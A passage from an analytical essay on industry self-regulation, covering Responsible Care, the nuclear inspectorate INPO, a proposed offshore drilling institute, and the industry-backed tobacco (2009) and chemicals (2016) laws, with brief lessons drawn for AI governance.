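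The final version, published in 2013 and covering 3,278 plants, was less favourable to the programme. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar non-members, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. On that estimate, joining offset about four years of average reductions. The result changed a good deal between versions, so the exact figure is not very reliable. The method also assumes that a company does not transfer cleaner technology between its plants. But neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average, and the early version found that it significantly reduced pollution at only about 1% of members' plants.

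### Accidents

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms between 1988 and 2001. They counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%.

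Their presentation slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members' plants had more accidents than non-members' in the raw figures, 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The favourable result depends on the correction for which companies joined. To make that correction, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic emissions that the Clean Air Act already obliged it to control. A company that had to install pollution-control equipment anyway would lose little by promising to cut pollution, so it had less reason to stay out. They argue that the equipment itself has no effect on fires or falls.

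The table gives their estimates for members' plants, in accidents per 100 plants a year.

| Type of accident | Without the programme | With the programme | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 4.31 | 1.32 | −2.99 |
| Process accidents and those linked to breaches of the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | −5.75 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.10 | 0.50 | −0.60 (not significant) |

The figures in the first column can't all be right. Process and code-related accidents are a subset of all accidents, so members could not have had 6.70 of them and only 4.31 accidents altogether. The first row also implies that, without the programme, members would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members. The model was estimated from only 304 accidents in 23,780 plant-years (a plant-year is one plant observed for one year), and the main result was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

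A simpler method gave a more believable figure. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran matched members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar records, and estimated that membership prevented 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year. Measured against members' actual record, that is a reduction of about 30%, which they value at $180 million a year. Matching can't account for differences that the records don't show, but both methods suggest that membership reduced accidents.

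Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the programme may have helped only at first, or that other companies caught up.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why the programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. An accident costs a company a lot in liability and insurance, and managers can prevent many accidents by being more attentive. Companies' chief executives had to sign the yearly reports and face their peers at regional meetings, which would have encouraged that attention. Cutting pollution usually means buying new equipment, and companies got little in return for cutting the many releases that the law did not restrict.

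### Outside audits

In October 2002 the *Duke Chronicle*, a student newspaper, reported in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* that Lenox thought the industry was getting cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. The association replied in the article that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system, and that a new security programme included outside verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform.

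The association had approved compulsory certification by outside auditors in June 2002. The requirement took effect in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to pass their first audits. They have had to renew their certificates every three years. Independent firms audit a company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) explains that the auditors check that a company has processes for setting environmental goals and working towards them. The standard does not set emissions limits for plants.

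Two studies compared members with non-members before and after the change. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. Their 2013 draft found hints of a larger fall among members in 2009 and 2010, but the average effect disappeared in most of their models. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

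These results don't prove that audits are useless. Severe accidents are so rare that only a large improvement would have shown up. Companies that knew in 2002 that audits were coming may also have made changes before 2005, which a comparison based on that date would partly miss. Finally, the researchers had to guess which companies were members between 2002 and 2004, because the association refused to share its membership records.

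### The association's own figures

The association presents the programme as a success. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) reports that since 2017 members have cut the most serious class of process safety events by 24% and their employees' rate of recordable injuries and illnesses by 26%. It also reports more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004. The council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports that members' sulphur oxide emissions per unit of output fell by 39% over a similar period, and their greenhouse gas emissions per unit by 14%. Their emissions of hazardous air pollutants, the figure closest to what the academic studies measured, fell by 6%, or less than 1% a year.

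Some of these improvements are large, but all of them compare members with their own past. King and Lenox showed why that comparison isn't enough. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole American chemical industry fell by nearly 50% during the years they studied, so members could truthfully have reported large reductions while improving no faster than companies that had not joined.

Measuring from 2017 also hides recent changes. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety and Security By The Numbers* (2025) reported that distribution accidents had fallen 35% since 2017, but a year later the reported reduction was 26%. Unless the association revised its data, these accidents rose by about 14% in between.

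### How far the programme served the public

Responsible Care probably made members' plants somewhat safer in its first decade, though nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. It did not make them cleaner than they would otherwise have been, and may have made them dirtier. One would expect this mixed result if companies kept the promises that also saved them money.

It is harder to judge whether the programme delayed something better. Michael Givel, who used the association's once-confidential documents, argued that it was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. If so, it did not succeed for long. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. In 1992, for instance, the federal workplace safety agency imposed its own rules on process safety. The association later backed the new federal chemicals law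 of 2016. The growth of regulation shows that binding rules were achievable, so a legislator in 1989 would have been wrong to treat the code as a substitute for them, though it may have been worth having as a supplement.

In 2011 the commission that investigated the BP oil spill recommended that offshore drillers set up a self-regulating body modelled on Responsible Care. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, nobody had evidence at the time that Responsible Care or any similar programme reduced accidents. The commitments AI companies made in Seoul resemble the original programme more than the reformed one, since each company designs its own safety framework and no outside auditor has to certify it.

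The chemical industry had a public record that covered both members and non-members of Responsible Care, but King and Lenox say that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. A legislator who lets an industry try a voluntary code can still require every company, whether or not it signs, to report the same kinds of results. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell in ten years whether the code had any effect. For AI, the reports could cover serious incidents and the results of specified tests.

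## The nuclear industry's own inspectorate after Three Mile Island

Responsible Care relied on chief executives embarrassing one another and had no sanctions to back this up. American nuclear utilities had already set up a similar system in 1979, but theirs was backed by an insurer and a federal regulator that could make ignoring it expensive.

In March 1979 part of the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, melted. By April and May many utilities wanted "a mechanism to help each other focus on safety", an industry leader recalls in a transcript held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. In October a presidential commission recommended strict government standards and told the industry to police its own standards as well. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December.

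The main study of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which draws on more than a hundred interviews. According to Rees, each utility had operated in isolation before the accident. They learned from it that the worst-run plant in the country could turn the public against all the others, hence the book's title.

### How INPO inspects and ranks plants

*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of the report by the commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives the fullest short account of INPO's methods. At that time 26 utilities ran 104 reactors on 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's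 data, two weeks on site, and one or two more on the report. INPO avoided checklists because it did not want managers merely to tick boxes.

INPO gives each plant a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5. Every year its president meets privately with the utilities' chief executives and reads out every site's grade. In 2011 about 40% of sites had a 1, 40% to 50% had a 2, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Other executives might offer to lend the weakest company some of their staff.

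This is a harder audience than the chemical executives faced, because it hears inspectors' findings instead of each company's assessment of itself.

INPO's grades also affect premiums at Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that charges highly rated sites less. NEIL requires a policyholder either to belong to INPO or to show that it has equivalent oversight. No utility has tried the second option, and according to AM Best, a credit-rating agency, NEIL underwrites essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says that the institute has never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would limit a utility's ability to get insurance. NEIL covers the owner's losses on the site, and federal law limits the owner's liability to everyone else. NEIL's premiums therefore don't reflect the full harm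 an accident could do to the public, though the precautions that reduce the owner's losses mostly reduce that harm too.

INPO can hire good inspectors because its members fund it and it matches industry salaries, which government agencies usually can't do. Its budget is now about $110 million a year.

### Peach Bottom

INPO had no legal power to close a plant, and this limited what it could do at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. According to TMIA, a local campaign group, INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" there in December 1984 and called the problems longstanding. When the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy them, they scheduled more inspections and meetings and sent sterner letters, but the plant kept running for more than two years.

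On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down. TMIA recounts that operators had been sleeping on the job, playing video games and having rubber-band fights. The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order. INPO's president, Zack Pate, called the plant "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", in a statement reproduced in TMIA's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom*.

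The company now needed the NRC's permission to restart, which gave INPO's opinion much more weight. INPO visited again in October and found little sign that anyone was holding corporate management to account. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a recovery plan, INPO convened an industry panel, which condemned the plan. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. After that, according to the commission, everyone in the industry understood that INPO had clout.

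Peer pressure alone failed at Peach Bottom from 1984 to 1987. Combining it with regulation worked, but two years late. Without INPO's inspectors, the regulator might not have acted when it did, and would have found it harder to tell a utility whom to put in charge.

### The safety record

American utilities have not had another accident like Three Mile Island. That is weaker evidence for the inspectorate than it sounds, because such accidents would be rare even in a badly run industry. In 1985 an NRC commissioner said the agency put the chance of another severe accident within twenty years at about 50%, according to *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO. If the risk had stayed at that level, the industry would still have had about a one in four chance of reaching 2026 without such an accident.

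More frequent events give better evidence. The table shows some of the indicators that INPO published in 2007. A scram is an emergency shutdown of the reactor, and 7,000 hours is roughly a year of operation. The capability factor is the share of a plant's maximum output that it was able to produce.

| Indicator | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scrams per 7,000 hours (median) | 7.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
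| Capability factor (median) | 62.7% | 71.7% | 91.1% | 90.4% |
| Worker accidents per 200,000 hours | 2.1 | 1.03 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

By the end of 2024 the median capability factor was above 93%, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Scrams rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years of record lows. By 2030 INPO wants to halve the number of serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level, but it admits that this is proving difficult.

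These improvements are large, but it is much harder to say who caused them. Every American utility with a reactor has belonged to INPO from the start, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they did for the chemical industry. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) mentions a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. Any such study has to rely largely on timing or on differences in how well members complied.

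Scrams fell by 84% in INPO's first decade. That fits the theory that INPO made a difference, but the NRC was also imposing new requirements after the accident, and the operators of a young fleet of reactors were learning how to run them. Most of the improvement in the capability factor came in the 1990s, when electricity markets were opening to competition and owners had more to gain from keeping reactors running. Even a utility that cared only about profit would want fewer scrams, since a simple one costs a plant about $10 million, INPO's Jeff Place told Camacho. Some of the progress also came from replacing worn steam generators.

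INPO's work also overlaps with the other explanations. Operators learned much of what they did through INPO, which collects more than 2,000 reports of operating problems a year and sends out the lessons. The NRC accepts INPO's accreditation of training programmes as a way of meeting NRC rules. INPO says it takes pride in the industry's success but does "not take credit" for it, and the evidence supports little more than that. INPO probably made plants safer, but nobody has shown how much of the 84% is due to it.

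### What everyone missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel, probably over several years. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure and had begun to bulge.

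*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, examined the NRC's part. NRC inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and clogging the air monitors, but they did not realise what it meant. The agency rated the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer throughout the years when the corrosion was probably spreading, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions. In 2001 the NRC asked utilities with similar reactors to check for cracked tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002. The NRC let it wait until mid-February, although the agency estimated the risk to be above the level it generally accepted.

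GAO did not review INPO, but INPO was evaluating every plant about every two years, so at least one of its teams probably visited Davis-Besse while acid was corroding the reactor vessel head. *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation* reports that an NRC task force concluded that the agency, the plant and the nuclear industry had all failed to follow up on relevant operating experience. Collecting and spreading that experience is one of INPO's main jobs. INPO called the episode a defining moment and required every plant to discuss it and look for unexplained conditions at its own site.

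The two inspectorates were supposed to catch each other's mistakes, but at Davis-Besse they had similar blind spots. The indicators in the table could not have helped, because a reactor with a corroding lid can run for years without a scram. Both bodies also give less attention to plants that perform well. INPO made this more explicit in 2021 with a policy under which stronger plants rely more on themselves and weaker ones get more visits. This is a sensible use of limited staff as long as the ratings are right, but the NRC had wrongly given Davis-Besse a good rating.

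### Secret grades

INPO does not publish its grades or reports. It argues that plant workers speak frankly to inspectors only because the information will stay private, and that they would stop if outsiders misused it. This is plausible, since a worker who expected his remarks to appear in a newspaper or in court would be more careful. The regulator, the NRC, still learns some of what INPO finds. The two organisations meet regularly, and INPO encourages plants to show the NRC their evaluations. If a plant fails to report something the law requires it to, INPO must make sure that the NRC hears of it.

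The public, though, cannot check INPO's inspections. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough and that it has a conflict of interest because the industry funds it. In the early 1990s the consumer group Public Citizen compared INPO's evaluation of the Davis-Besse plant with the NRC's public one and reported discrepancies. The NRC replied in 1994 that the two evaluations differed in scope and detail but substantially agreed.

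INPO's grades for Davis-Besse in the years before 2002 would show whether fellow operators had noticed what the NRC missed. If INPO published grades after, say, ten years, outsiders could check whether low grades generally came before trouble, and workers would have little reason to be less candid. Secrecy also does INPO some harm. According to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), people outside the utilities it serves sometimes don't understand what it contributes.

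### When the regulator steps back

INPO's thoroughness may tempt a regulator to do less. POGO quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987, the year of the Peach Bottom shutdown, that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself".

A 2025 executive order told the NRC to reduce unnecessary burdens in its oversight, and NRC staff have proposed streamlining inspections. The NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does", and has defended the plan for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. But that culture developed under NRC oversight, and at Peach Bottom it took an NRC order to make the utility listen.

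Several of the new companies planning reactors are reluctant to join INPO. Of nine in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors, only one, Natura Resources, has joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hopes to join this year, and an adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Some of this reluctance is reasonable, because INPO built its methods around large conventional reactors and many of the newcomers have only designs on paper. But a start-up with one small reactor has far less to lose from an industry-wide backlash than a utility with a dozen large ones, and an accident at the start-up could do just as much damage to the utility. Insurers may end up forcing the newcomers to join. The first question about any plan to copy INPO for AI developers is also whether an accident at one company would hurt the others.

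### An INPO for offshore drilling

The Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 men in April 2010 and spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico for months. In January 2011, the oil spill commission proposed a safety institute for the industry. Responsible Care was one precedent, but the commission took most of the design from INPO, including inspectors on loan from member companies and audit scores that would go to boards and insurers.

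The commission had evidence that the companies could do better. From 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, though many of the same companies drilled in both. The commission also thought the government had more leverage than in nuclear power, because the public owns the oil under the seabed and the government could make membership a condition of a lease.

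It also identified obstacles. Utilities run a few known designs at fixed sites. Drillers move between wells, use varied technology and compete with one another, so they have more secrets to protect from visiting inspectors. Drillers also worried about antitrust law. The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) also found that the two industries had similar safety problems but differed significantly.

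The commission insisted most on independence from the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote the industry's safety standards and also lobbied for the industry. Industry representatives told the commission that API's standards had increasingly become a "lowest common denominator" that almost any operator could meet. The Interior Department had adopted many of them as regulations. For years API had also resisted a federal requirement that every company have a full safety management system, which the government imposed only after the spill. INPO, by contrast, does not lobby or publicly promote nuclear power, because that would damage its credibility.

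The oil industry moved quickly to prepare its response to another blowout. By July 2010 four of the largest companies had committed $1 billion to equipment for containing a leaking deepwater well. For prevention, API set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation in 2011. The center promotes audits of its members' safety systems and shares lessons from incidents, but it has no equivalent of the private meeting where INPO's president reads out every company's grade.

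## Two federal laws backed by the industries they regulate: tobacco in 2009 and chemicals in 2016

Oil companies spent years resisting a federal requirement for safety management systems, but two other industries asked Congress for regulation. Philip Morris backed the Tobacco Control Act of 2009. The American Chemistry Council, the association behind Responsible Care, backed the Lautenberg Act of 2016, which rewrote the main law on toxic chemicals.

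Critics accused each industry of writing the law to suit itself. That accusation combines three questions: who wrote the text, what its industry backers gained, and whether the public ended up better off than under the law that would otherwise have stayed in force. For both laws, only some of the answers support the accusation.

### Why Philip Morris changed sides

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued. In March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the FDA that power. Soon after winning, Philip Morris began asking Congress to give the agency some of that power.

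In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone looked for the company's reasons for supporting regulation in about 3,000 internal documents, which it had to release after a 1998 legal settlement with the states. Publicly, Philip Morris said it wanted predictable rules. It had chosen its public explanations after commissioning 12 focus groups, whose members found talk of business benefits more believable than talk of ethics. In 2001, senior vice-president Steve Parrish told the board that regulation would help people see the company as normal and legitimate. A company poll that year found that 50% of adults had an unfavourable view of Philip Morris, but only 35% did once they knew that it supported FDA regulation. The company also thought some regulation was inevitable and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than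 from a later Democratic one.

McDaniel and Malone conclude that Philip Morris supported regulation mainly for the sake of its image. Their method may have slightly favoured that answer, because one of their first search terms was "societal alignment", the company's name for its effort to look responsible. Other documents suggest additional motives. Landman describes a 1998 paper in which the company lawyer Mark Berlind recommended supporting regulation to preserve the existing system, in which adults may choose to smoke. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009), in *Compromise or Capitulation?*, quote a company legal paper from 1998 that proposed leaving the government to inform smokers of the risks. They think Philip Morris hoped to shift legal liability away from itself.

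The company also led the market. Glantz and colleagues argue that even a perfect law would have helped it, since regulation tends to preserve the status quo. Advertising limits, for example, do more harm to a small brand trying to win smokers away from Marlboro than to Marlboro, which mainly needs to keep the smokers it has. This is a version of raising rivals' costs, and it helps explain why the other large manufacturers opposed the bills that Philip Morris favoured.

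Philip Morris publicly called those rivals obstructionists, but their opposition suited it. One of its lawyers told a member of Congress that the opposition would "keep the effort from being construed as 'pro-tobacco'". The contrast would also make Philip Morris look like a good corporate citizen, according to a memo quoted in SourceWatch's *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco*. The split in the industry showed only that the bill was worse for some companies than for others, though legislators may take such a split as a sign that a bill is tough.

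### From the company's drafts to the 2009 Act

Philip Morris's law firm, Arnold and Porter, wrote several model bills before the company published its position in March 2001, and the company gave bill language to members of Congress. That year it favoured two Republican bills, one by Senator Bill Frist and one by Representative Tom Davis, but tried to hide its support. Parrish told the *Washington Post* that the company had "significant problems" with the Davis bill. Meanwhile, according to McDaniel and Malone, the company's public relations firm appears to have prepared talking points, an op-ed and a letter to potential co-sponsors for Davis to use.

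The company also gave legislators polls that made its position look like the natural compromise. One survey asked voters to choose between no further regulation (53%) and regulating the industry almost out of existence (41%). It then asked whether they would accept a middle course close to what Philip Morris wanted, and 70% said yes. Many other proposals would probably have done well after two such extreme options.

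Both 2001 bills failed. In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a broader bill by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine. The American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association, the American Lung Association and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also supported it. That bill failed too. McDaniel and Malone suspect that the company knew it would, though they found no documents from 2004 to test the idea. Congress passed the Act on 12 June 2009. Glantz and colleagues describe it as a compromise between Philip Morris and the tobacco control groups, on terms negotiated several years earlier.

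The table sets the company's position in about 2001, as McDaniel and Malone describe it, against the Act.

| Subject | What Philip Morris wanted | What the Act did |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | Adults keep the right to smoke | The FDA cannot ban all cigarettes or require a prescription |
| Ingredients | No power to remove all nicotine or spoil the taste | The FDA can lower nicotine, though not to zero, and can order harmful ingredients removed |
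| Warnings | Text only, on 25% of the pack | Pictures and text on half of the front and back |
| "Light" and similar labels | Still allowed | Banned without the FDA's permission |
| Marketing | Limits only on advertising that children see | The FDA's 1996 rules on marketing to young people, with power to add more |
| "Reduced risk" products | Judged by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged by the effect on the whole population |
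| State rules on advertising | Kept the federal ban on them | Largely lifted the federal ban on them |

The company got what it wanted in the first row and part of the second, which protected its existence, but lost on most of the others. "Industry-written" describes the 2001 bills much better than it does the Act.

Two further clauses helped established cigarette makers. Products already on sale on 15 February 2007 could stay on the market without FDA approval, while most later products needed it. The Act also banned strawberry, chocolate and other flavours but exempted menthol, the only commercially important one. About 70% of the cigarettes African Americans smoked contained menthol. Congress left the FDA to decide on menthol later, with advice from a scientific committee that included three non-voting members from the tobacco industry.

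### Preemption in the tobacco laws

Cigarette makers had used federal law to block state law before. A 1965 statute required the first health warnings on cigarette packs and barred states from controlling cigarette advertising. Glantz and colleagues think the companies won in the long run. The warnings gave them a defence when sick smokers sued, and 44 years later American warnings were still the weakest in the world.

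Philip Morris fought hard to keep that arrangement. When Frist's staff drafted a clause repealing the 1965 preemption, the company's chief lobbyist told them it would "do everything in our power to kill this bill". The 2009 Act nevertheless let states and cities regulate most cigarette marketing, and confirmed that they could restrict or prohibit sales. In exchange, the Act reserved product design for the federal government. States had required cigarettes less likely to start fires, while the industry blocked similar action in Congress. The Act preserved those fire rules, but a state can no longer set its own limit on nicotine.

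This division allowed Massachusetts to ban the sale of menthol cigarettes in 2020 and California to do so in 2022. A broader preemption clause would have prevented both bans.

### The Tobacco Control Act in practice

The FDA concluded after years of study that menthol's cooling effect makes smoking easier to start and harder to quit, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration has withdrawn a federal rule* (2025). In 2022 it proposed a ban. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) reports a Rutgers University study of the 175,000 comments the FDA received over three months, 97% of which were form letters opposing the ban. Nearly half of the letters shared wording with campaigns by Reynolds American or by Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA. Altria had supported the 2009 law that gave the FDA its authority over tobacco.

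The Examination concludes that the campaign seems to have worked, but the timing only partly supports this. The FDA had those letters in 2022 and still sent a final ban to the White House in October 2023, according to Christensen's *Trump administration withdraws proposed menthol ban*. The ban stalled there after lobbying from several groups and in the run-up to an election. *Into the Ashtray* (Gaulkin, Petrikovsky and Clissold, 2025) dates its withdrawal to 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump took office. *Three Federal Tobacco Regulatory Measures Up for Change in 2025* (Network for Public Health Law, 2025) attributes the withdrawal to donations by a Reynolds subsidiary, the largest corporate donor to a pro-Trump political committee. The donations may have contributed, but President Biden's White House had already held the rule for more than a year.

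The picture warnings have not reached cigarette packs either. Manufacturers challenged the FDA's first set as a violation of free speech, and an appeals court struck it down in 2012, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*. The FDA issued 11 new warnings in 2020, and the companies sued again. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld a delay of the new warnings because the agency had probably exceeded its narrow authority to adjust them by adding two, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*. Philip Morris asked for text-only warnings in 2001, and although Congress chose pictures instead, its packs still carry only text.

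In the last days of the Biden administration, the FDA proposed cutting the nicotine in cigarettes. A Rutgers researcher quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden's Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut* called this the "ultimate tobacco end game strategy" and thought the current administration might be giving it low priority.

The approval process has been hardest on new products. Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) describes a huge backlog of applications and an agency that routinely misses the legal deadline for deciding them. Some of those products may be less harmful than cigarettes, yet cigarettes already on sale in 2007 needed no approval. The pressure now is to loosen the rules. Abutaleb, Rumney and Prentice reported in *Big Tobacco comes out on top after FDA shake-up* (May 2026) that looser rules on vapes and nicotine pouches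 could let hundreds more products onto the market. In September the FDA (2026) announced a review of its approval rules.

### Whether the tobacco law served the public

Public health specialists disagreed about the Act before it passed. *Policy Coherence in US Tobacco Control* (Yang and Novotny, 2009) called FDA authority an essential part of a national tobacco programme, and the four large health groups had accepted a compromise to get it. Opponents feared that the compromise would rehabilitate the industry. A 2005 post on the blog Tobacco Analysis, *New Research Suggests FDA Tobacco Regulation Would Be Enormous Victory*, cited McDaniel and Malone's findings as a reason to reject the bill. In the company's own polling, 63% of Americans agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to think cigarettes could be safe, which gave some support to the opponents' fear. The Act tried to prevent that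 impression by forbidding advertisements that imply FDA endorsement.

Without the Act, the FDA would have had no authority over cigarettes, and states would have had little over cigarette advertising. The Act also brought in the flavour ban, ended "light" labels, and limited marketing to young people. Smoking has continued to fall, but it was falling before 2009, so the trend can't show how much the Act contributed. Critics feared that supporting regulation would improve Philip Morris's image, but it helped the company little in court, at least at first. Philip Morris cited that support when the Justice Department sued the industry for racketeering, but lost in 2006 and again on appeal three weeks before Congress passed the Act.

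The Act probably left the public modestly better off. It is harder to say whether a clearly stronger law was available. Glantz and colleagues point out that the terms dated from a period of Republican dominance, and that supporters did not reopen them after the 2008 election, when Democrats controlled Congress and the presidency. This is a reasonable criticism of their tactics, but a tougher Senate bill had failed in 1998, and the whole industry would have opposed a bill that Philip Morris did not support. Congress could have set a deadline for the decision on menthol, which would have been politically easier for the sponsors than a ban in the Act itself.

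### Why chemical makers wanted a stronger federal law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA power over industrial chemicals, but it left about 62,000 chemicals already on the market without review. Restricting these chemicals was so difficult that the EPA restricted only about five in four decades. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, and the agency largely stopped trying to restrict existing chemicals.

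A weak federal law suited manufacturers until states started to impose their own restrictions, for example on bisphenol A in baby bottles and flame retardants in furniture. Companies then had the usual reasons to want one federal rule. They also stood to gain from a stronger EPA, because customers would have more reason to believe its judgement that a chemical was safe. By 2015 the EPA, the states, environmental groups and the American Chemistry Council had all published principles for reform, according to the House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2015). In *Written Statement of Michael P. Walls* (2015), the council's vice-president told a House subcommittee that April that he was very happy to support its draft.

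The Senate's version began in 2013 with a bill from Frank Lautenberg, a New Jersey Democrat, and David Vitter, a Louisiana Republican, which 26 more senators backed (U.S. Senate, 2015). Lautenberg died shortly after they introduced it, and Tom Udall, a New Mexico Democrat, took his place as its Democratic sponsor.

### The name in the file

In March 2015 Udall's office circulated a new draft as a Microsoft Word document. *Questions Raised on Authorship of Chemicals Bill* (McCumber, 2015) reported that the document's properties listed "American Chemistry Council" as the company of origin. Senator Barbara Boxer, a California Democrat, said that lobbyists should not write a bill meant to protect the public from their own industry. The Nation's *Did the Chemical Industry Write Its Own Oversight Legislation?* added that Udall had raised tens of thousands of dollars from chemical interests and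 that the council had run a television advertisement for him.

Udall's spokeswoman gave a more ordinary explanation, according to Food Packaging Forum's *Authorship of chemicals bill questioned*. She said the document started in his office and went out to interested parties, and that someone at the association saved it and sent it back. A year later, Udall repeated in the Senate that he and the other sponsors had written the bill (Udall 2016, *Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Bill*).

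Nobody has settled which account is right, and the answer would reveal less about the association's influence than it might seem to. Whoever created the file, a lobbyist could have changed a few crucial words or a senator's staff could have rewritten all of it. Even on Udall's account, the association had an editable copy and returned it. Other groups had copies too, so a legislator would learn more from a list of the changes that each group requested and the sponsors accepted, but Congress does not publish one.

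### The price of a federal rule

The dispute over substance was mainly about states' power to regulate chemicals. The March 2015 bill would have stopped states from adopting new restrictions on a high-priority chemical once the EPA began to assess it, possibly years before any federal rule. It would also have stopped them from enforcing state rules identical to federal ones. Boxer and Edward Markey of Massachusetts offered a stricter rival bill. Maura Healey, the Massachusetts attorney general, backed it because it preserved the state's power to protect residents, according to *AG Healey Supports U.S. Senate Bill That Protects State Against Toxic Chemicals*, from her office.

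The Environmental Defense Fund worked with the bill's sponsors and supported it, while the Environmental Working Group opposed it. Critics particularly disliked a clause that would let the EPA set a chemical aside as "low priority" without a full evaluation. One critic quoted in EcoWatch's *Battle Lines Are Drawn* called this "effectively a hall pass for the chemical".

The rival bill did not pass, but the main one moved towards its critics before President Obama signed it in June 2016. States regained the power to enforce identical rules. The Act kept the low-priority category but required the EPA to have enough information to justify placing a chemical in it. The early block on state action survived in a narrower form:

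- It did not apply to the first ten chemicals that the EPA evaluated.
- It ends when the EPA publishes its evaluation or misses the deadline for it, which is at most three and a half years.
- States kept restrictions that they had adopted before 22 April 2016.
- After the EPA clears a chemical or issues a final rule, states lose the power to restrict it, but only for the uses and risks that the EPA examined.

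The association therefore gained less uniformity than it had sought. Under the last clause, states can still regulate any use that the EPA leaves out of its evaluation, so a narrow federal review further reduces uniformity. Anthropic's June framework for AI would likewise limit preemption to the subjects that the federal regime covers, but the chemicals law also returns power to the states when the EPA is late.

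The EPA finished its first ten evaluations under the 2016 law by January 2021 but missed the deadline for all of the next twenty, so the law's temporary block on state action over those chemicals lapsed. States also remained free to act on most of the long-lasting "forever chemicals" known as PFAS, which the EPA had not evaluated under the law. Maine and Minnesota have since passed bans on many kinds of products that contain them.

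### Ten years of the chemicals law

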